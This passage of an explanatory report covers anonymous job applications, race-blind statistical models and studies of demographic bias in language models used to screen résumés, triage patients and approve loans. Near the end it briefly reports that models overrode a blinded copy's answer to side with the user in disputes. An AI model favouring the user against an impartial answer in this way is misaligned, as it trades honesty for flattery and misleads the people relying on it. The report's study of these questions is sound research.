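| Job with a male recruiter, women | 1 in 167 | 1 in 17 |
| Job with a male recruiter, men | 1 in 34 | 1 in 59 |

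The gap in interview rates between minority candidates and others widened from 2.4 to 13 percentage points, and the gap in hiring rates widened by 3.7 points. Firms held as many interviews as before, so anonymity shifted interviews from minority candidates to others. The firms also filled their jobs as quickly and kept as many new employees after the probation period.

Hiding applicants' names had no effect on women's chances on average, because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Male recruiters strongly preferred men when they could see names, and interviewed women more often when they couldn't. Female recruiters showed the opposite pattern to a lesser degree. The figures for hiring by male recruiters are based on very few hires, so their exact size is unreliable, but they suggest that hiding a name until the interview can affect who finally gets the job.

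Male recruiters with anonymous CVs could favour women for their sex only if they guessed it, so the women's lead must have come from the content of the CVs, remaining clues to sex, or chance. The same applies to the 13-point gap between minority candidates and others, which arose from what was left on the page, such as qualifications and work history.

### Lost allowance or unusual volunteers

Behaghel and colleagues suggest that employers can't make allowances for a candidate's background if they can't see it. If a CV shows that someone lives in a deprived neighbourhood, an employer may attribute a gap in employment to a shortage of jobs there. Without the address, the same gap may look like a sign of unreliability.

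This could hurt minority candidates even if the employer has no prejudice and makes no guesses. Suppose an employer deducts 10 points for an employment gap, but only 4 if the applicant comes from a group that has trouble finding work. Half of 100 minority applicants and a quarter of 200 other applicants have a gap, so each group has 50 people with gaps. When the employer can't tell the groups apart, it deducts the average, 7 points, from everyone with a gap.

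| Points deducted | Background visible | Background hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Minority applicant with a gap | 4 | 7 |
| Other applicant with a gap | 10 | 7 |
| Average minority applicant | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Average other applicant | 2.5 | 1.75 |

Minority applicants go from a small advantage to a clear disadvantage. The average deduction for a gap is 7 points in both columns, so an auditor who measured only that average would see no change. The disadvantage arises because the employer has lost the information that let it read a gap differently for different people, not because it has started to use gaps as a substitute for race. Dwork and colleagues want a measure of similarity to take into account the kind of information the employer lost.

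The rival explanation is that the firms that volunteered were unusually willing to hire minority candidates. Employers who discriminate have little reason to join a trial that would stop them, while those who want to hire more minority candidates may be glad to take part. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* reports that volunteers who received ordinary CVs interviewed minority candidates at twice the rate of firms that declined to take part. Those volunteers interviewed 1 in 10, so the firms that declined must have interviewed about 1 in 20. That is close to the rate among volunteers who received anonymous CVs, so anonymity may have made employers who favoured minority candidates behave like other firms.

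These explanations differ on whether the French trial is a case of displacement. If the volunteers simply gave minority candidates a bonus, it hid most of a disadvantage of about 13 points that came from the rest of the CV. Anonymity would then have exposed that disadvantage without increasing the effect of any proxy. If the volunteers instead made allowance for minority candidates' employment gaps, anonymity increased the penalty for those gaps, which is displacement. Anonymity would hurt minority candidates with unbroken work histories only under the first explanation.

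Some evidence favours the allowance explanation. Employment gaps were more common among minority candidates, and volunteer firms that could see names gave gaps less weight when the candidate belonged to a minority. But an employer who wants to hire minority candidates might overlook their gaps for that reason alone, so this pattern doesn't fully distinguish an allowance from a preference.

In their 2011 report, Behaghel and colleagues argued that the mix of firms that volunteered could not fully explain the result, because not all of them were exemplary employers. They also found no sign that firms receiving ordinary CVs had changed their behaviour because researchers were watching. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) gives both explanations, which are compatible. The mix of firms may determine how many employers make allowances, and the loss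 of those allowances may then cause the harm.

Early in the trial, advisers worried about extra work and dissatisfied recruiters, and from January to March 2010 they offered anonymous CVs to fewer than half of the eligible workplaces. About half of the workplaces that received the offer refused it. Participation therefore depended on both the advisers' choices and the firms' willingness, and the participating firms probably included few employers who would have made no allowances for minority candidates or would have penalised them. The government dropped the policy in 2015, partly because of the trial, although J-PAL notes that a mandatory scheme might have had quite different effects.

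### Trials in city governments

In a pilot from February to December 2020, the city of Helsinki anonymised applications for 13 job titles, including secretary, youth worker and planner. Individual managers could not choose whether to take part. *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* (Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola, 2023) compared these jobs with the city's other jobs before and during the pilot.

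Across the city's jobs, 4% of applicants with foreign-sounding names got an interview, compared with 8% of those with Finnish-sounding names. The pilot raised the interview rate of applicants with foreign-sounding names by about 5 percentage points relative to the others, enough to close the gap. The effect on hiring was at least as large. Kanninen and colleagues found no significant change in women's chances, and no sign that people hired anonymously earned less or left sooner, though the estimates for pay and job duration are imprecise.

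The result comes from a small pilot, with 99 vacancies, 2,773 applicants and 62 recorded hires. If about 7% of the applicants had foreign-sounding names, as in the city as a whole, a five-percentage-point effect on hiring amounts to about ten people. The city also recorded the hired person's name less often for the pilot jobs than for others, which could distort the estimate.

Kanninen and colleagues could confirm anonymisation for only 44 of the 99 vacancies. If those 44 produced the whole effect, anonymity must have raised their interview rate by about 11 percentage points, which is more than the 8% rate for applicants with Finnish names. It is more likely that the city anonymised some vacancies without recording it, or that managers who knew about the pilot changed their behaviour anyway. The direction of the effect is therefore more credible than its size.

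Helsinki gives only limited support to the view that the French result came from the choice of firms. When the city made anonymity optional in 2021, the managers who used it were more often men, younger and Finnish-speaking, whereas managers' characteristics had not predicted its use during the pilot. But Kanninen and colleagues had no measure of how much each manager discriminated, so they can't say whether these volunteers were more or less favourable than other managers to applicants with foreign names.

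Helsinki also hid different information. Managers saw how long an applicant had worked but not the dates, so they couldn't see most employment gaps or misread them. The city also removed language skills and the names of schools and universities, both common proxies for ethnic origin. Helsinki's better result could therefore come from making the scheme mandatory, from removing more proxies, or from hiding weak credentials, such as employment gaps, together with the background that explained them.

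The Gothenburg study also compares parts of a city administration that used anonymous applications with parts that didn't. Åslund and Nordström Skans (2007), in *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?*, controlled for applicants' qualifications in detail and found that anonymity increased the chance of an interview for women and for people of non-Western origin. Women also became more likely to get a job offer, but immigrants did not.

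Employers in Gothenburg may have discriminated at the interview, when they could see who the applicants were. Eurofound, the EU agency for research on working conditions, cautions that the estimates are too uncertain to show this. An employer that redacts résumés for a screening model but interviews in person could also discriminate at the interview.

A large German trial mainly tested whether employers could use the method in practice, so it offers weaker evidence on who gets hired than the French lottery. In *Anonymous Job Applications in Europe* (2012), Krause, Rinne and Zimmermann argue that the effect depends on how an employer behaved beforehand. Anonymity can reduce discrimination where it exists, but it can also stop an employer from giving disadvantaged applicants extra consideration. The difference between the French and Helsinki results fits that argument.

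Anonymity can also change who applies. Helsinki advertised the pilot jobs as anonymous and received more applications for them. The share from women rose by about 6 percentage points, while the share from people with foreign-sounding names fell by about 3, though the fall was not statistically significant. Partly for this reason, Kanninen and colleagues couldn't establish that the pilot increased the share of people with foreign-sounding names among all those hired, even though each of these applicants had a better chance.

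### Prediction with race left out

Lenders, courts and government agencies also use statistical models to predict how people will behave, and usually leave race out of them. Unlike a human reader, such a model applies the same formula to everybody. When someone refits that formula to data without race, weight can shift to inputs correlated with race, as in the earlier neighbourhood example.

*Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) examines this problem using models that predict which unemployed people will use up their benefits, so that agencies can direct help to them. If an agency drops race from such a model, the remaining inputs absorb part of race's predictive power. Pope and Sydnor propose fitting the model with race included, then assigning everyone the average value for race when making predictions, so that the other inputs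 reflect only their own predictive power.

The neighbourhood example shows how much accuracy each approach loses. Suppose its original formula, $2x - 3a$, now describes a real outcome exactly. As before, $x$ measures experience, $a$ is 1 for group members (40% of the population), and $z$ is 1 for residents of the neighbourhood. The gap in the table is the average difference between members and non-members with the same experience.

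| Formula | Gap | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| With the attribute: $2x - 3a$ | 3 | 0 |
| Refitted without it: $2x - 0.3 - 1.8z$ | 1.125 | 1.35 |
| Average value for everyone: $2x - 1.2$ | 0 | 2.16 |

Removing the neighbourhood's proxy effect as well as the attribute closes the gap but makes the predictions less accurate. This trade-off applies to linear models in general. Refitting finds the most accurate formula that doesn't use the attribute, so no other formula without it can be more accurate on the same data.

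In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), Yang and Dobbie studied models that help judges in New York City decide whom to detain before trial. The models in common use all exclude race, but nearly every input correlates with it. Yang and Dobbie found that these correlations produced substantial proxy effects that disadvantaged Black defendants. Two alternative models that removed these effects would have led judges to detain considerably fewer Black defendants. Both use race while fitting the formula, an approach discussed later with other methods of correction.

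The comparison between race-blind models and models without proxy effects shows that leaving race out is not enough to remove its influence. But a model that used race openly could have produced an even larger racial gap, so the finding doesn't imply that courts would treat Black defendants better by putting race back into an ordinary model.

A race-blind mortgage model can widen racial gaps without inferring race from proxies. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compared a traditional model of mortgage default with a machine-learning model. The machine-learning model was more accurate, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the change. A flexible model can infer a borrower's probable race from a combination of income, loan size and credit score. It can also capture patterns that have nothing to do with race, such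 as a default risk that rises steeply below a certain income. Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the wider disparity to such patterns.

A model's training records can matter more than which inputs it uses. Ceccon and colleagues tested this by altering seven datasets, including data on credit, employment and reoffending. They removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data, changed some of that group's good outcomes to bad ones, and strengthened or weakened the proxies for group membership. They trained models without the sensitive attribute and tested them on unaltered data. Biased outcomes combined with strong proxies did far more harm than a shortage of data about the group.

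Biased records can create a gap between groups in a race-blind model's predictions when its inputs include proxies for race. Suppose that 60% of people in two equally large racial groups repay their loans, but the records wrongly show half of one group's good borrowers as defaulting. The recorded repayment rates are then 60% and 30%. A race-blind model with no proxies predicts 45% for everyone, which is wrong but creates no gap between the groups. If the remaining inputs identify the groups perfectly, the model predicts 60% for one group and 30% for the other, as it would if it were given race.

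Race-blind models can also lose the ability to allow for people's backgrounds. Ceccon and colleagues note that police attention to poorer neighbourhoods biases crime data against Black Americans. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, an arrest is weaker evidence about a Black defendant than about a White one. A model that includes race could learn to give the arrest less weight, as long as the outcome it predicts is not biased in the same way. A model without race has to treat both arrests alike, as French employers had to do with employment gaps.

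### When hiding the label narrows a gap

Whether anonymity helps depends on what the label was doing before. Let $R$ be the disadvantage a group suffers because of everything else in the application, and $D$ the further disadvantage that comes from the label. When the label is visible, the gap is

$$G = R + D$$

If hiding the label doesn't change how everything else is treated, the gap becomes $R$. The gap narrows if the label was adding to the group's disadvantage and widens if the label was offsetting it. On this reading, $D$ was about −11 points among the French volunteers, meaning the label had offset most of a 13-point disadvantage. In Helsinki, $D$ was about +5 points, and little disadvantage remained once the label was hidden. Displacement or a lost allowance would increase $R$ itself.

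Anonymous applications narrowed the interview gap for ethnic minorities in both city administrations but widened it among the French volunteers. Only in Helsinki is there also evidence of a smaller gap in hiring. The same rule applies to race-blind statistical models. Leaving out race narrows a gap when including it would have lowered a group's scores, though proxies preserve part of the gap. The group can lose, however, when race would have corrected a misleading input.

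Gao and colleagues found that some language models favour Black-sounding names, so these models seem closer to the French volunteers than to Helsinki's managers. If such a model also marks down employment gaps or less prestigious colleges, deleting names could increase the disparity against Black applicants even if the model gives no proxy more weight than before. An employer can check for this before adopting redaction by running the same real applications through the model with and without names and comparing the recommendations for each group.

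## Whether language models recover attributes that have been removed

Deleting names from résumés hides race from a language model only if the model can't infer it from the rest of the résumé. Models can usually infer race when a résumé contains strong clues, such as a declared language. It is much less clear how often they act on what they could infer.

### Guessing ethnicity from anonymous résumés

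Tan and colleagues based their Singapore résumés on 100 job advertisements from 20 occupations, leaving out any that required a particular language or ethnicity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one résumé for each advertisement, with small weaknesses such as a missing secondary skill, so that a change could raise its score as well as lower it. The researchers then added a section listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, with five versions for each of the eight combinations of ethnicity and sex, and kept everything else the same. One version for a Malay man lists Malay, the martial art silat, crowd control at a mosque's Friday prayers, and gym workouts. One for a Caucasian man lists French, Spanish, captaining a rugby team, and weightlifting.

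The researchers first asked models to guess each applicant's ethnicity and sex. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For Malay applicants, precision is the share of résumés labelled Malay that have Malay markers, and recall is the share of résumés with Malay markers that the model labels Malay.

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

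If a model labels 100 résumés as Malay, gets 90 right and misses 30 other Malay résumés, its precision is 0.9, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.82. A perfect score is 1. The models' average F1 across groups ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for sex.

To find out which clues mattered, Tan and colleagues removed them one category at a time and tested Gemini 3 Flash. Its score for ethnicity was about 0.97 with only the language line left, and fell to 0.130 without that line. Random guesses among four equally common groups would score about 0.25, but the prompt told the model to answer "Unsure" if a résumé had no markers. Languages didn't help the model guess an applicant's sex. Its score for sex rose from 0.474 with languages alone to 0.774 with activities added, and to 0.980 with all four categories.

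This doesn't show that deleting the language line alone would hide ethnicity, because the line was always removed last, so 0.130 is the score for résumés with no markers at all. A résumé without the line could still mention Friday prayers. Chen and Xiao's models could usually tell an applicant's background from prose alone, so deleting declared languages probably isn't enough.

The task was also fairly easy. The markers were deliberately stereotyped, and the prompt gave the model the role of a demography classifier, a worked example and an instruction to make a best guess "based on stereotypes". Thirty-two volunteers in Singapore did just as well, and scored perfectly on ethnicity once they had seen all the markers.

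Results can differ when the clues are less obvious. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* examined German résumés and found that ethnicity was only weakly recoverable between applicants with German and Turkish associations. The clues to gender were mostly a small, stable set of gender-neutral word choices. An employer therefore can't assume that all attributes are equally recoverable, or that removing gendered grammar hides an applicant's sex.

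### How the Singapore markers affected hiring decisions

Tan and colleagues tested hiring decisions in two ways. In a head-to-head test, the model chose between a résumé with markers and the same résumé without the added section, or called a tie. The model saw each pair twice, once in each order, and a tie counted as half a win. In a scoring test, the model rated each résumé separately from 1 to 100, and the researchers recorded how often each group's résumés got the highest score for the job. The table gives averages across the 18 models.

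| | Head-to-head test | Scoring test |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal result for every group | Wins 50% of comparisons | Gets the top score in 100% of jobs |
| Average result | About 60% | About 30% |
| Gap between best and worst group | 6.5 points | 6.3 points |
| Same gap when the model gives reasons | 7.2 points | 7.2 points |

The 60% win rate is hard to interpret because the comparison résumé lacked the whole section, so models may have preferred a fuller résumé. The differences between groups are more informative. Of the eight groups, Chinese men most often came first in both tests. Indian applicants did worst in the head-to-head test and Malay women in the scoring test. Men ranked above women of the same ethnicity in the scoring test, but in the head-to-head test only Chinese and Caucasian men did.

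Asking the model for two or three sentences of reasoning before its decision didn't reliably narrow the gap between groups. The gap shrank in nine models and grew in nine in the head-to-head test, and it shrank in eight and grew in ten in the scoring test. Neither split differed significantly from chance. The researchers also told four smaller models that identical candidates should receive identical scores, and the gap barely changed.

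Some of the markers could be relevant to a job, as when a robotics club suggests technical skill. Tan and colleagues therefore repeated the head-to-head test on four models with résumés that differed only in the language line. The version with Chinese languages won most often in all four, and the gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 points. Clubs and hobbies therefore can't fully explain the preference, but the usefulness of the languages still might. About three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so a model might treat Mandarin as an advantage with customers even when the advertisement doesn't ask for it.

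### Separating names from descriptions

Redaction usually removes an applicant's name and pronouns but leaves the adjectives they use about themselves. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of these two kinds of cue separately. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised public résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills but differed in name, title, pronouns, a clause about affiliations and languages, and descriptions that people associate with one sex, such as "empathetic" for a woman or "decisive" for a man.

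Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and small models from the Llama and Mistral families) estimated a salary for every version, suggested jobs and wrote a short recommendation. None of them is among today's strongest models. Each played two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert with fairness training. The male version got a higher average salary estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0 to 2.8%.

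For 300 of the résumés, the researchers also swapped the descriptions, pairing men's names and pronouns with the descriptions written for women, and vice versa. Four models estimated salaries for only the Black and White versions of these résumés. The table shows the results for the ordinary recruiter as a percentage of the average estimate for the original female versions.

| Model | Effect of a male name, title and pronouns | Effect of male-coded descriptions | Combined gap |
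|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −0.4% (not significant) | +1.0% | +0.6% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% | +2.5% |
| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% | +3.7% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% | +3.7% |

For the senior expert role, the name and pronouns had a significant effect only in Llama, while male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all four models.

If the descriptions had the same effect after redaction, deleting names and pronouns would cut DeepSeek's gap from 2.5% to 1.0% and leave about two-thirds of Mistral's. Keita and colleagues didn't test that assumption, because they never deleted the names.

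The descriptions may also contain job-relevant information. The phrases for men include "senior manager" and "board committee chair", and those for women include "people manager" and "team lead". The male advantage remained in all ten combinations of model and role when both versions said "business leader", though it was statistically clear in only six. The adjectives still differed in those pairs, so this check doesn't isolate the effect of the name.

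### Dialect as a proxy for race

A person's dialect can suggest their race even when the text doesn't mention it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a method that linguists use to study prejudice. They took tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in standard American English, and asked models to describe the writer of each. They also used unrelated tweets in the two dialects, which are less controlled but more like real writing. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

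Models associated speakers of African American English with traits such as laziness and with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a short text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. Texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and texts with random errors didn't produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing didn't adequately explain the stereotypes.

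When Hofmann and colleagues asked openly about African Americans, the models trained with human feedback gave only positive descriptions. The researchers compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which had. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the open stereotypes rose from 0.22 to 1.05, while that of the dialect stereotypes went from −1.15 to −1.03, which wasn't a significant change. The training seems to have widened the gap between the two by improving only the open stereotypes. The dialect stereotypes are leftover proxy bias rather than displacement, because they didn't become significantly stronger or less favourable. The comparison covers one pair of models, both now old, which may also have differed in other ways.

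### Why names and dialect give opposite results

More recent models show an even sharper contrast between names and dialect. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about people described in short texts. One experiment changed only the first name in 211 biographies. The other used 15 self-introductions, each written in both standard American English and African American English.

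| Share of yes answers to whether the person is | Black name compared with White name | African American English compared with standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +3.1 points | −30.5 points |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 points | −14.8 points |

All 19 models leaned towards Black names on hireability but against African American English. Törnberg suggests that developers trained models against the kind of bias that is easiest to notice. An auditor can easily see that a model scores "Lakisha" lower than "Emily" for the same text, but the link between dialect and race is harder to check systematically. The result for self-discipline fits this explanation, because it suggests that training corrected the answer to one well-known question about Black names and left other stereotypes in place.

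Törnberg didn't compare models before and after training, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. We also can't directly compare the sizes of the two gaps, because a whole text in dialect is a much stronger cue than one first name. Some of the dialect penalty may reflect an assumption that the person can't write in the style an office expects. Törnberg points out that African American English follows its own consistent rules, so using it isn't evidence of poor education. An employer could still genuinely need standard written English for some jobs, and that requirement would burden Black applicants more, which is a question of disparate impact.

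Dialect may influence a model more when it ranks people than when it rates them one at a time. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had three models rate tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and politeness, using pairs with the same meaning in different dialects. The gap between the dialects was generally larger when a model saw both tweets at once. In DeepSeek-V3, the standardised gap, which is the average difference divided by how much the differences vary, grew by about 52%. The head-to-head test in Singapore couldn't detect such an effect because it compared each résumé only with one that had no markers, and never, for example, a Malay applicant with a Chinese one.

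Explicitly labelling the dialect widened the gap in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini when models saw the tweets side by side, but narrowed it in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama when they saw the tweets separately. The narrowing fits Sun and colleagues' suspicion that safeguards work better when a model notices that race is involved. But the label changed together with the dialect, so the labelled gap combines the effects of both. Measuring the effect of the dialect alone would require keeping the label, or the person's stated race, the same in both versions.

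Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This narrowed the gap for half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but had inconsistent results when it compared them. A developer who tests a fix only on separate ratings could therefore overestimate how well it works in a ranking tool.

### Why recovering an attribute doesn't prove its use

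A model that can name an applicant's ethnicity when asked may not infer it while scoring a résumé, or may infer it without changing the score. A gap between groups can also arise without the model inferring ethnicity, for example if it scores Mandarin speakers higher or associates a certain club with ability. The Singapore study found both accurate guesses of ethnicity and unequal outcomes, but it didn't show that the guesses caused the outcomes.

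Its results also vary in a way that is hard to explain by how well the models can infer ethnicity. The models that guessed ethnicity all did so with high accuracy, but the average gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 3 points in Llama 4 Maverick to 12 in Gemma 3 12B. Chen and Xiao's models recognised most backgrounds but gave nearly equal scores.

Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the ethnic group in 504 complete résumés. Across the four models, 98.5 to 100% of the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions were identified correctly, so Llama must have identified at least 94% of each group. But when Llama estimated salaries as an ordinary recruiter, none of the 30 comparisons between ethnic groups showed a significant difference, whereas 17 of the 30 did for GPT-4o mini. Llama's estimates were noisy enough that a difference of about $1,100 wasn't significant, so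 it may have used ethnicity a little. Even so, Llama's ability to identify the groups would have been a poor guide to how it set their salaries.

A name can reveal much less than the rest of a résumé. In the same check, the models identified only 46% of Black applicants from their names and titles. The complete Black versions of the résumés also mentioned organisations such as the National Society of Black Engineers, so an employer who deleted only the names would have left those clues in place.

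A model can also contain information that doesn't affect its answers. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, studied how Mistral-7B represents people's identities when it predicts their survey answers. Robbani measured how closely the model's representations of various groups matched real differences in opinion, then altered those representations to see whether the predictions changed. Altering the most accurate type of identity information had no reliable effect, while the clearest effect came from altering one of the least accurate types. Changing a person's entire identity in the prompt moved the predictions by less than 2% of their error. The study tested survey predictions rather than hiring decisions, but it shows why finding race in a model's activations isn't enough to conclude that race affects its answers.

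Researchers therefore have to change the information and see whether the decision changes. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) did this for credit decisions by pushing a model's activations in a direction associated with race, and found that this could affect the outcome. A search for individual internal features for race was less successful, possibly because many features each carry part of the information. Pushing activations also doesn't show how much race affects decisions when nobody interferes with the model.

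PopResume, a résumé dataset that Keita and colleagues cite, distinguishes gaps between groups that arise through qualifications from those that arise through demographic proxies.

### Leftover bias or displacement

Most of these experiments are best read as evidence of leftover proxy bias, because each measures a proxy's effect in only one condition. Tan and colleagues measured the effect of languages and hobbies when no names were given, and Karvonen and Marks added college affiliations to anonymous résumés, while Keita and colleagues measured the effect of descriptions with names and pronouns always present. Subtracting one study's result from another's wouldn't estimate displacement, because the studies use different proxies, models and tasks.

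How an employer should respond to a penalty depends on whether it is left over or displaced. Restoring the names wouldn't reduce a penalty that existed before redaction, so the employer would have to remove the markers as well or change the model. If redaction caused part of the penalty, restoring the names could reduce it, though the model might then respond to the names.

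## Whether telling a model to ignore an attribute works

An employer that doesn't want to redact résumés can instead tell the model to ignore race and sex, which takes almost no effort. In some tests, such an instruction closed the gap between groups, but in others it did little or widened the gap.

### An instruction that closed a gap

The best result comes from a study of mortgage lending. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real US mortgage applications and made six versions of each, listing the applicant as Black or White with one of three credit scores. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White ones, and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Adding the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each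 question eliminated the approval gap and reduced the interest-rate gap to 0.14 points. An instruction to comply with fair-lending laws worked less well, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest-rate gap.

The same study measured the effect of proxies when the application didn't state race. Distinctively Black names lowered the approval rate by 1.3 points and raised interest rates by 0.10 points. Living in the city with the state's largest Black share, rather than the smallest, raised interest rates by 0.06 points. But Bowen and colleagues gave the "no bias" instruction only when race was stated, and never when they varied names and cities. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether a model told to ignore stated race would rely on names or cities instead.

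### Smaller gaps, but less like blind decisions

A model can close the gap between groups without deciding as it would if it didn't know a person's race or sex. Christian and Mazor tested for this directly, using 65 short scenarios that each ask for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion, where yes always favours the person. They wrote each scenario for two sexes and four races, which gives 520 versions, and added a redacted version of each scenario that omits race and sex and uses "they" as the pronoun. The scenarios come from an older dataset in which most prompts meant to differ only in race also differed in other wording, so they rebuilt them from templates.

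They recorded how strongly each model leaned towards yes, measured in logits:

$$\text{response} = \ln \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}$$

A response of 0 means yes and no are equally likely, 2 means an 88% chance of yes, and 4 means 98%. The table shows the average absolute difference between a model's response to a full scenario and its response to the redacted version.

| What the prompt added | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
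|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| What would you have decided if you didn't know? | 5.46 | 9.24 |

All three instructions moved the answers further from the blind ones. They also mostly reduced the differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black people under every instruction, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under two.

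An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a model's response to a redacted loan application is 1.0.

| | White applicant | Black applicant | Gap | Average distance from the blind response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.5 (62% yes) | 1.5 (82% yes) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Told to ignore race | 4.0 (98% yes) | 4.2 (99% yes) | 0.2 | 3.1 |

The instruction nearly closes the racial gap, but the model now approves almost everyone, whereas the blind model would approve 73% of the time. Similarly, both models in the experiment leaned towards yes more when told to ignore race and gender than they did on the redacted scenarios. In contrast, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two bias-mitigation prompts made models less likely to hire in a hiring task, without reliably reducing gender bias.

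A shift that affects everyone equally matters little to an employer that only ranks applicants, but a good deal to a lender that acts on each yes or no. Distances in logits can also look more alarming than they are, because a 9-logit rise from 4 to 13 leaves the answer at yes. GPT-4.1 was often close to certain, so we can't tell from its distance of 9.24 logits how many decisions changed.

Part of the extra distance may come from the wording of the instructions rather than from a failure to ignore race. For Qwen, the researchers also wrote the first words of the answer, which differed between instructions. Also adding each instruction to the redacted scenarios would show how much it changes answers when there is nothing to ignore.

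The experiment doesn't measure whether telling a model to ignore an attribute makes it rely on proxies instead. Its scenarios state race and gender outright and don't vary a college, a neighbourhood or any other proxy. If the model's decision moves away from the blind answer, the instruction changed it, but not necessarily by making the model rely on a proxy for race.

### Why the information is hard to ignore

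Models can have trouble discarding even a simple fact. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) told nine models that a meeting was on Thursday, then corrected the day to Monday. In eight of them, the odds of later predicting Thursday over Monday were roughly 2 to 10 times higher than after a control text in which Thursday was the day of a different event. The ninth model, Qwen2.5-7B, which is one of Christian and Mazor's two models, shifted away from Thursday instead. Some failures to ignore race may therefore come from lingering information, and others from overcorrection.

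Researchers disagree about whether telling a model to avoid a concept can make the concept more prominent, as telling people not to think of a white bear does. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) found this effect when models were told not to mention something, and it was stronger when longer text followed the instruction. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that a suppressed concept was still recoverable from a model's internal activity, but generally less so than when a prompt simply mentioned it. These experiments tested words and facts rather than decisions about people, so they make it plausible that models don't fully ignore an attribute when told to, but they don't show that this causes discrimination.

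Giving a model a copy of the scenario without race and gender doesn't make it answer as if it had never seen them, if the original is still in the conversation. Christian and Mazor asked models to rewrite each scenario without race and gender, supplied a correct rewrite as if the model had produced it, and told the model to consider only that version. Race and gender then had no significant effect on the answers. But Qwen's answers were 3.81 logits from those it gave when it never saw race or gender, and GPT-4.1's were 7.25 logits away. Both gaps were larger than with no intervention.

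### Letting a model query a redacted copy

A fresh copy of the model has no earlier text to ignore. Christian and Mazor provided a tool for querying such a copy. To use it, the model has to decide to call it, write a redacted prompt, and accept the copy's answer.

The models often failed at the first step, which was to call the tool. GPT-4.1 called it 24% of the time when told to ignore race and gender and 35% of the time when asked what it would have decided without knowing them. Qwen called it 30% and 8% of the time, respectively. When told not to discriminate, the two models almost never called it, perhaps because that instruction doesn't suggest that they should find out what a blind decision would be.

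The models' redactions were also imperfect. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in its calls under the first two instructions, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of calls under the first and 18% under the second. Qwen usually left them in. Some calls omitted the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation.

The third step went much better. Christian and Mazor wrote correct redactions themselves, showed each model its blinded copy's yes or no, and recorded the model's final answer. Both models overwhelmingly accepted the blind answer. Their responses were closer to the blind ones than under any other method, with no significant bias for or against a group. This shows that the models will defer to a blind decision, though they may not reliably carry out the steps needed to get one. An employer could avoid the first two steps by having software redact the application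 and send it to the model directly.

The models overrode the copy more often in a different test, which involved disputes between the user and someone else, such as a roommate. The redacted copy was given both sides but not told which was the user's. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's answer 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't, and Qwen showed a similar pattern. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models sometimes sided with the user knowingly, though a recorded override doesn't show why the model made it.

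### Instruction and redaction side by side

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models rate the urgency of emergency patients, using 9,346 pairs of case descriptions that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. They compared two methods on the same cases: telling the model in the prompt to rely only on clinical severity and not let demographics influence it, and removing the patient's name, age and gender.

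Their main measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs in which the two versions get different ratings. It is hard to interpret, because some models give different ratings to the same text. Once the name, age and gender are gone, the two versions of a case are identical, yet Nemotron 3 Super still rated them differently in 63.5% of pairs. Random flips should favour men and women equally, so it is more informative to look at their direction. If $f$ is the flip rate and $r$ is the number of flips that rate the woman less urgent divided by the number that rate the man less urgent, then women's net disadvantage is

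$$f \times \frac{r-1}{r+1}$$

The table applies this to the published figures. Each number is a percentage of all pairs, and a positive number means the model rated women less urgent more often than it did men.

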